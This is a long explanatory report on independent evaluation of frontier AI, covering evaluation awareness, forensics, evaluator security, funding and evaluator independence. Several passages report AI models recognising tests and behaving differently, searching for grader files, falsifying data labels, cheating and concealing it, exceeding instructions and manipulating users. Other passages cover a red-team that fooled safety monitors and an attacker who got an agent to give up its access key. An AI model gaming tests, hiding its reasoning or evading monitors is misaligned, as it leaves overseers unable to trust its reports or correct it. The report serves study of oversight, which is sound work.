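Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, gives auditors ideas about what to test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that Anthropic built to look for flaws in other models. One agent examined a model's internals and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then confirmed this by questioning the model.

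Anthropic also tested whether this agent could find a goal that researchers had trained a model to keep secret, a challenge the company had previously set for human research teams. The agent succeeded 42% of the time. A different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted. The agents are useful for finding flaws, but these results are too weak to show that a model has none. The agents often missed planted flaws, and natural ones might be harder to recognise.

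### Models that recognise a test

The bound of 1 in 2,400 also holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and evaluators have growing evidence that it might not. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed awareness of being tested in 1% to 2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for an experimental model. Some models searched the computer for files with names such as "grader.py" to find out how the test would score them.

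Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs, found higher rates in September 2026, when it had three days to test Astra. At one high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Rates from different tests aren't directly comparable, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence of an increase than the comparison with the earlier figures.

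Hobbhahn's experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested can change what it does. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. OpenAI also accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

Apollo's test of Astra shows how this limits the statistics. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, with instructions explaining the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none. The 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on the rate of falsification in such runs. Yet Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often recognised a test and the evaluators had little time. More runs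 of the same kind would have lowered the bound, but Astra could still have recognised them as tests.

Apollo had faced the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it couldn't properly evaluate the model's alignment, citing the model's strong awareness of being tested.

But a model that recognises a test may also look more dangerous than it is, if it attacks a target because it believes the target is fake. The AI Security Institute said it didn't know how far Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected its attacks. The institute also noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described part of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A model may also misunderstand a test's purpose. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's assessments, it was completely wrong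 about what the test measured in about 70% of samples, Forkast reported.

The simplest way to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested is to read its chain of thought. Apollo Research (2026) describes this as a primary method, provided the company gives evaluators access to the text. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less often than its predecessor but could often still tell tests from real use. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting results much, and expects later models to notice tests more and mention them less.

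Written reasoning may also be becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI asked models to control the form of their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. For passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this control could more easily keep its suspicions out of its reasoning.

Evaluators also try to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had Astra continue them in a simulated workspace. When OpenAI showed another model the real and simulated versions and asked which was real, that model chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks. It had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in tasks where neither mentioned being tested. This makes the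 improvement more credible, although either model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. Ivanov says his method, LURE, has produced tests that models can't distinguish from real use.

Rewording a test can expose a different fault. METR found that Opus 4.6 pretended to be aligned on paraphrased versions of some published test prompts, but not on the originals. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong article, reports that METR took this as a sign that training had fitted the model to the exact wording. If companies train models on tests or similar material, later results become less reliable, so evaluators need a steady supply of new tests.

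Researchers can also look for details that let a model recognise a test. In a METR note of November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models were getting better at distinguishing alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Test builders can correct these details, but they may have to do so again for every new model.

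The most direct response is to study what models do outside staged tests. In its study of four companies, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of bad behaviour and synthetic demonstrations. It relied more on real incidents and on cheating in its own tasks, and it rated incidents by how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this. Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but most belong to the companies. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was less pessimistic, telling NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

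### Security and incident forensics

Evaluators need security skills both to attack a company's safeguards and to investigate accidents. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a researcher played the part of an AI model and tried to do forbidden things without being detected. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors. But METR added that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. A current model would have to do much of that planning in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

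Forensics works backwards from the damage to its cause. An investigator puts logs from several computers in order, matches each action to an agent and checks whether the agent's reasoning fits what it did next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's account, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Stating these limits is part of the skill, because readers might otherwise apply findings about one week to the whole incident.

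### Subject knowledge

A good engineer can measure how often a model answers a biology question, but may not know whether the answer would work in a laboratory. A realistic test of whether AI helps novices is a randomised trial, in which participants are assigned at random to work with or without the model. Biologists have to choose the procedures and judge the results, while statisticians work out how many people the trial needs. Luca Righetti, who helped run such a trial, published five lessons from it in METR's notes in February 2026.

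Readers of company reports need this knowledge too. The LessWrong article on Astra examines OpenAI's biology results closely, but its writer admits to lacking the time and expertise to judge the choice of tests or where the danger threshold should be. Outsiders without a biologist can check whether a company followed its own threshold, but not whether the threshold makes sense.

### Reviewing arguments, policies and statutes

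A company's case for releasing a model usually combines test results with claims about safeguards. A reviewer breaks the argument into separate claims, asks what evidence supports each one, and looks for steps the company left out. METR did this with its own work in September 2026, when it published the claims that would have to be true for its agent monitor to be effective, the evidence for each, and the remaining gaps.

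In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. The argument is plausible, but it has a gap because the number of cases OpenAI caught doesn't show how many it missed. METR accepted that a traditional test before release could not settle the question, and that doing so would take deep access to internal systems.

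Reading a system card takes similar care, because one mistaken figure gives a company an easy way to dismiss a critic's stronger points. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, rightly highlighted the 12% rate of attacks in the AI Security Institute's test. It also claimed that less serious flags were almost exactly as common as before. But in OpenAI's simulation of real coding work, such flags fell by about 30%, from 19.46% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% for Astra.

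The document may also change after publication. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised its sections on alignment and test awareness. It removed a chart comparing models and added a warning that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability. Later that month, it corrected some health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. A watchdog needs to save dated copies to tell which version a company relied on.

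Anyone reading a statute has to work out which developers it covers, what they must publish and when the duty applies. In METR's notes, Miles Kodama, Michael Chen and Garrett Xu summarised California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's code of practice. They wrote the summary for staff at AI companies, but watchdogs can use it as a list of duties to check. Other public records require more technical knowledge. Epoch AI, for example, checks its estimates from satellite images against building permits.

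### Reporting uncertain results

METR got three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

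The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR reported all three estimates, rather than only the 11.3 hours that its usual method gave, and said that none was a robust measure of the model's ability.

METR still had to say whether the model was dangerous. It judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR based this judgement partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It named this evidence, so readers could see that the conclusion did not depend only on METR's own test.

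Plain reporting is hardest when a result is surprising. METR (2025) described this problem after studying how AI tools affected experienced programmers' productivity. It wanted to prevent predictable misunderstandings without distorting the result to fit its own views.

### Keeping secrets

Evaluators who work with unreleased models have to protect what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public material to secrets that only a few METR staff may know. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating the model can use it or see its answers, and they use the codename even among themselves.

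The rules cover small slips as well as stolen files. A calendar entry on a meeting-room screen can reveal that METR is working with a company. Denying that METR has access to a model can also reveal information, because a later refusal to comment would then suggest that it does. Staff must also be careful about betting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. They may compare companies' published results, but they shouldn't say that no company is close to a particular ability, since listeners could take that as a hint about unreleased models. The rules therefore prevent some of the best-informed people in the field from speaking freely about it.

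METR also had to defend itself against outside attackers in 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A fault silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. METR (2026) reported that an attacker asked one of the agents for its access key and was given it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, spending about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free.

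METR didn't notice sooner because its ordinary tests also use huge amounts of computing power and often produce strange errors. The credits were free and had no spending limit, so METR had no bill from which it could have spotted the problem. The researcher had no access to sensitive information, which limited the damage.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into letting them in. At the time, a fault in METR's public transcript viewer allowed outsiders to query unpublished data, including some output from sensitive models that was in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or read any private data. METR had switched the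 tool off early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the fault.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. The March theft shows why an evaluator can't rely on certification alone. An independent auditor had examined the security controls on METR's evaluation platform for the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), but the theft began on a personal server outside that platform. This account comes mostly from METR itself, though an outside security firm confirmed its findings about the March incident. METR's openness is useful to smaller evaluators, which hold similar secrets and may have less money to protect them. Companies can also fairly cite such incidents when they limit access.

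### Recruitment, training and pay

People usually enter this work from another profession. METR's hires in the first half of 2026 included researchers from leading PhD programmes, former METR contractors who were engineers, and a non-profit founder. Many of its earlier staff came from AI companies. Robin Bloomfield of Adelard worked in nuclear safety, where written safety arguments have a much longer history, before he advised the British government on AI evaluations. Nicholas Carlini, who was at Google DeepMind when he spoke at a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation, started out testing the security of ordinary software.

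Much of the training happens on the job. New METR staff, for example, get individual lessons in confidentiality, in which they practise answering a colleague's awkward questions without giving anything away. At the 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence called for a reliable supply of trained people, including lawyers and auditors as well as AI specialists, according to Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog.

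Pay makes recruitment harder. In an appeal to donors, METR said that it has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier companies, and that because of those companies' "skyrocketing" pay, hiring depends partly on fundraising. METR didn't give a figure for the pay gap, and it has an interest in stressing the problem when it asks for money. But it has a sound reason to compete for these people, since someone who doesn't understand how companies train their newest models will struggle to find the flaws in a safety argument about them.

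Watchdogs and campaign groups seem to lack, above all, people who can run a serious test of an AI agent and interpret the result. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could read OpenAI's policy closely, but it relied on a public ranking to challenge the company's claim about autonomy. An engineer and a statistician could have tested the released model directly, although the result would still have depended on how well they got the model to perform at its best.

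## Who pays for outside scrutiny?

Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of the outside scrutiny of frontier AI. Governments, investors and the developers also contribute, and developers let some evaluators use their models for free. The source of the money affects what work gets done. A law firm might pay to find out which model reads contracts best, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether a model could escape its developer's control.

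### METR's finances

METR depends almost entirely on donations. In 2024, its first full year after leaving ARC, contributions of $13.6 million made up 99.7% of its revenue, according to the tax filing summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It earned nothing in fees. METR spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries. None of the staff named in the filing earned more than $244,000 from METR, though related organisations also paid several of them. It ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at its 2024 rate of spending.

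METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the conference organisation TED that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million. The stated purpose of the grant was for METR to develop tests of how well AI systems act as autonomous agents, and to help companies and governments run them.

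In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems, among other things. CNBC (2026) compared this sum with the $13.6 million from 2024, but commitments aren't the same as a year's income. METR's share of the Audacious grant was larger than all the contributions it recorded in 2024, so some of the grant must belong to other years. The $71 million may also have to last several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the sum to an annual rate of $142 million, which would be right only if METR raised the same amount again in the next six months.

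METR names more than a dozen supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), some of its funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put considerable money into research on the dangers of AI.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded METR $120,000 outright and pledged another $428,000 in matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. Funders usually pay matching funds only as other people give. Small donors can contribute through every.org, which passes their gifts to METR in batches, with no restrictions on how METR spends them.

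Public bodies contribute too. The UK's AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR describes the European contract as a small part of its income.

METR takes no money from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* adds that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Its *Why donate?* also rules out donations from employees of frontier developers, including gifts they direct someone else to make, which prevents them from giving anonymously through a charitable fund. The rule probably costs METR a lot in donations, because many people who understand its work and can afford to support it work for those companies. Because METR refuses fees, its donors also pay for work that helps the companies. For example, its investigation of the Hugging Face attack helped explain a failure at OpenAI,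 but METR took no payment from OpenAI for it.

METR accepts free credits for using companies' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all provided them, and Barnes said in 2024 that companies had done so for METR's early research. METR calls the amount significant but doesn't give a figure. The credits stolen in March 2026 were worth about $600,000, equal to 7% of METR's total spending in 2024, which gives some idea of the scale. With enough donations, METR could pay for its own use of public models, but it would still need a company's permission to test an unreleased one.

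### Fees and investment

Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, CNBC reported. That is more than half of what METR raised in six months, but METR's donors want research, while Vals AI's investors presumably want a return, so Vals AI has to sell something. Businesses choosing between models are natural customers for its benchmarks, and their fees could make an evaluator less dependent on developers. However, these businesses probably would not pay for tests of dangers that mostly threaten other people.

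Epoch AI is funded by donations and client fees. Its *Funders* page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and for investment firms and public bodies. The work for OpenAI included developing FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. The page doesn't give the fees, but Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It spends any profit on its mission, mainly on its public research.

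Before taking on a client, Epoch considers whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence. It sometimes accepts work it can't publish, such as advising governments on sensitive topics. Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so its finances depend partly on the success of the industry it studies.

Developers sometimes pay outsiders to build tests. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that in July 2024 Anthropic offered funding and access to its experts to organisations that could develop reliable measures of advanced AI capabilities. These programmes can produce better tests, but the company decides which proposals to fund.

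Anthropic also pays directly for Accenture's embedded evaluators, for which the two companies plan the billion-dollar investments described earlier. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what independence requires. They said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Those conditions would allow a company to pay a fixed fee, but Accenture's use of Claude Code is hard to reconcile with the first.

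### Grants for regulators, policy groups and campaigns

Government bodies also rely on outside evaluators, and philanthropists sometimes pay for that work. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, made five grants totalling almost $1.2 million in the first half of 2026. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) explains what each was for.

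| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people, for a European AI Office consortium |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month project to run manipulation tests for the same office |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and media work in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions |
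| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity |

The first two grants in effect subsidise a regulator. The European AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026, but Founders Pledge judged that the office lacked the capacity to enforce standards on manipulation. Donors could provide money before that deadline, whereas a public budget might have taken longer, but the office may depend on donors again when it needs the next set of tests.

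FAR.AI's earlier work shows what such a grant might achieve. Founders Pledge says FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

The grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and to Future Matters paid for influence and organisation, not model testing. The centre, a British think tank, wants to protect bodies such as the AI Security Institute, which Founders Pledge believes has lost some political support. The institute helps fund METR, so a successful campaign would also help protect some of METR's income.

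Policy and campaign groups can do much of their work without special access to models or large computing bills, so a small grant goes further for them than for an evaluator. But $100,000 is less than half of what METR paid its highest-paid technical employee in 2024, so a watchdog would need two or three such grants every year to hire a similar engineer. AI companies also fund advocacy. Anthropic, for example, has donated to the group Public First Action.

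### Dependence on a few donors

Epoch AI lists its larger donations individually, and most of the money comes from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, including a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with a stated amount add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 96% of the total. Its share of Epoch's whole income is lower, because the list leaves out donations under $70,000, fees from clients and the size of one grant from Schmidt Sciences.

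Most of this money was for general support, which lets Epoch choose its own projects. Coefficient Giving set aside about 7% for specific purposes, including $2.74 million for the public data-centre tracker. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Epoch, Epoch would probably have to shrink or take on much more paid work, and its clients already include the companies it studies. Free public databases might be among the first projects cut, since they bring in no fees.

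Reserves like METR's give a group some months to replace a lost donor. Another organisation may also take over the work. Future Matters, for example, runs two international coordination groups that their previous hosts could not sustain.

Having several funders protects a group less if the same funders support many other groups. METR and Epoch both receive money from Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the European AI Office. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000 to Epoch directly and supplied the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant to METR. If a few of these funders lost interest in AI, several groups might have to make cuts at the same time. METR's list of supporters doesn't include amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on any one of them.

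Large donors may also have a financial interest in the developers. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major backer of Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. According to Forbes, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a non-profit. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

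METR's list includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. It does include pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, without identifying their donors, so Bass's claim about METR is unproven. Epoch's dependence on Coefficient Giving is publicly documented, but that alone doesn't show that Moskovitz's interest in Anthropic has affected Epoch's work.

### A pooled fund

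Developers could pay for scrutiny without each choosing and paying its own evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each company would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie say is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Philanthropists could add to the fund.

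The fund would choose and pay each company's assessor. It could also set the fee, so a company could not punish an assessor by cutting its pay. Assessors would have to meet standards for experience and security, and the fund would assign them to a different company after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference.

If three developers spent $20 billion, $60 billion and $100 billion in a year, they would contribute $10 million, $30 million and $50 million, for a total of $90 million. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year, so the fund could pay for one at each company and have most of its money left. Finding enough qualified auditors might be harder.

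Unless the fund's contribution formula counted rent as well as capital spending, the owner of a data centre might have to pay much more than the developer training models there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from other companies, and rent doesn't usually count as capital spending by the tenant. The fund would also need a way to check how much of a company's spending was for general-purpose AI.

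Competition law is another difficulty, because regulators might suspect collusion if rival companies jointly decide which evaluators get work and what they earn. Koivula and Tlaie therefore propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They cite the AI Safety Fund, an existing research fund that the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran for its backers.

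Someone would still have to choose the board. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If the forum also controlled the board, the companies could collectively favour lenient assessors, even though no company could choose its own. A board with a majority of outsiders would reduce this risk but might make companies less willing to join.

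A voluntary fund also can't make a company join. A company that refuses saves money and avoids the fund's assessors, which gives the others a reason to leave. Even a company that pays could deny an assessor the access she needs. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments. They acknowledge that this would be difficult because AI risks could be global and affect many parts of society at once, so they also call for stronger liability laws.

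Legislation could deal with refusals more directly. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require the largest developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. Governments would provide or arrange the funding so that evaluators didn't depend on any one developer. They could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes were high. Random assignment would stop companies from looking for the most lenient evaluator, but the framework presents it as an option, and without it developers could still choose their own evaluators.

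When it announced the Accenture agreement in September 2026, Anthropic said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". The following month, it added that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by citing the work's importance and urgency. That is a reasonable argument against waiting for new laws or for competitors to join a fund, but Anthropic could have asked an independent body to choose the evaluator and set the fee without waiting for either.

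## Can an evaluator that depends on a company be independent of it?

An evaluator is independent if it can publish an unfavourable finding without losing something it needs from the company. Refusing the company's money is only part of this. METR takes no fees from developers, but it can't test an unreleased model unless a developer gives it access.

### How an evaluator can depend on a company

Fees are the most obvious kind of dependence, but a fixed fee is fairly harmless on its own if the company pays it regardless of the result. The hope of repeat work is a bigger problem, because an evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose its next contract. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many evaluators are small and could come to rely on regular work from a single AI company.

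An evaluator's other business with a client can be worth far more than the evaluation. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than risk upsetting a valuable client.

Free computing and access to models create dependence without any payment, because a developer can refuse either one next time.

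An evaluator's staff can have personal ties to a company. Former employees of AI companies usually can't sell their shares straight away, so a new recruit may own part of the company she is evaluating. She may also have friends there, or hope to work there again. The evaluator can ask its staff to declare shares, but it can't easily find out who hopes for a job there.

A simple formula shows when such ties would tempt an evaluator who cared only about her own interests. Let V be the value of what she would lose by reporting honestly, L the loss she would suffer if somebody exposed a misleading report, and p the chance of exposure. Misleading readers pays when:

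V > p × L

Suppose an honest report would cost an evaluator $2 million in future contracts, while being caught misleading would cost her $10 million. A misleading report pays if the chance of being caught is below 20%. Most evaluators also care about the truth, so this calculation doesn't predict what they will do. But it shows what a reform could change: how much an evaluator stands to lose by being honest, how likely she is to be caught if she misleads, and what happens to her if she is caught.

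### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit each year. Normally, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports, and a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what the researchers estimated a full audit would cost in most cases. At that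 price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. By random selection, 233 moved to a new system and 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. At 45,000 rupees, it was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
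- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

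The old system produced many false readings. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported a legal reading 28.8 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Under the new system, the gap was 5.4 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the factories under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

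About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

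The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained above the limit. These factories had the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

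The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this change helped, but they did not randomize it separately. They also expect the changes to depend on one another. A higher fee would do little if nobody checked the work, and auditors who knew about the checks would still want a reputation for leniency if factories could choose whom to hire.

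### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they believe the underlying conflict exists in every market for outside auditors. The most useful lesson for AI may be that written rules can fail. Gujarat's auditors faced expulsion for false reports and a limit on how long they could keep a client, yet many still falsified readings. A conflict-of-interest policy is therefore weak evidence that an AI evaluator is independent unless someone can check the evaluator's work.

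Reputation may do more to keep AI evaluators independent than it did for Gujarat's auditors, because there are few AI evaluators and one that donors and journalists no longer trusted would lose most of its value. Duflo and colleagues say that reputation matters more in markets with few firms, but add that American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

Checking an evaluator's work is much harder in AI. A college could return to a factory and measure the same pollutant in the same place, and the law set a limit for it. An AI evaluator's result depends on how well she draws out the model's abilities, and there is often no agreed limit, so two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions. A second team could still repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, but only if the company kept that version and gave them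 access to it.

Random assignment is also harder when there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations and a handful of frontier developers. A new auditor could learn enough about a factory in a day, while an embedded evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors might need assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

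The biggest difference is that Gujarat's factories were legally required to submit audits and risked closure if they didn't, although roughly 30% of those in the experiment failed to submit one each year. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to admit an evaluator, so evaluators would still depend on them for access even with a central pool like Gujarat's.

### The letter of September 2026

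The letter that more than 100 researchers signed on the day of the Accenture announcement covers more than commercial ties. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories call on every frontier developer to embed outside evaluators, who should examine company practices and serious incidents as well as models. Their conditions include the following:

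- Evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". They should have full editorial control and should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier developer should own or govern them, they should have no other significant business with one, and they should accept no reward that depends on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
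- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and developers should help them to be.

A rule against evaluators doing other significant business with the companies they evaluate could benefit the forum's own members, because it would exclude many large consulting firms. But the rule is still sensible, since it directly addresses the conflict Arthur Andersen had as both auditor and consultant to Enron.

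The conditions leave out some kinds of dependence. A company could pay a fixed fee and hint that a favourable report would lead to more work. It could also give a critical evaluator less access next time. Neither would clearly break the rule on rewards, because the terms of the first job would not depend on the findings.

### Accenture and Anthropic

Accenture had significant business with Anthropic long before the evaluation agreement. In *Accenture and Anthropic launch multi-year partnership*, Anthropic (2025) described plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and create a dedicated Accenture business group with its own sales effort. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, and the companies planned joint products for banks, healthcare firms and governments.

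A serious finding about Claude could therefore damage Accenture's own sales. If Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, found that Claude sometimes concealed failed work, Accenture's consultants might have to explain this to a bank they had just persuaded to use Claude. The conflict could also affect Accenture's planned evaluations of other developers, because a harsh report on a competing model might help Accenture sell Claude.

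Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI and will bring that perspective to its tests. This is a fair point, because a firm that installs AI systems may notice failures that a laboratory test would miss. Accenture's clients would also suffer if it hid a dangerous fault. But Accenture could share its experience with an evaluator that had nothing to sell.

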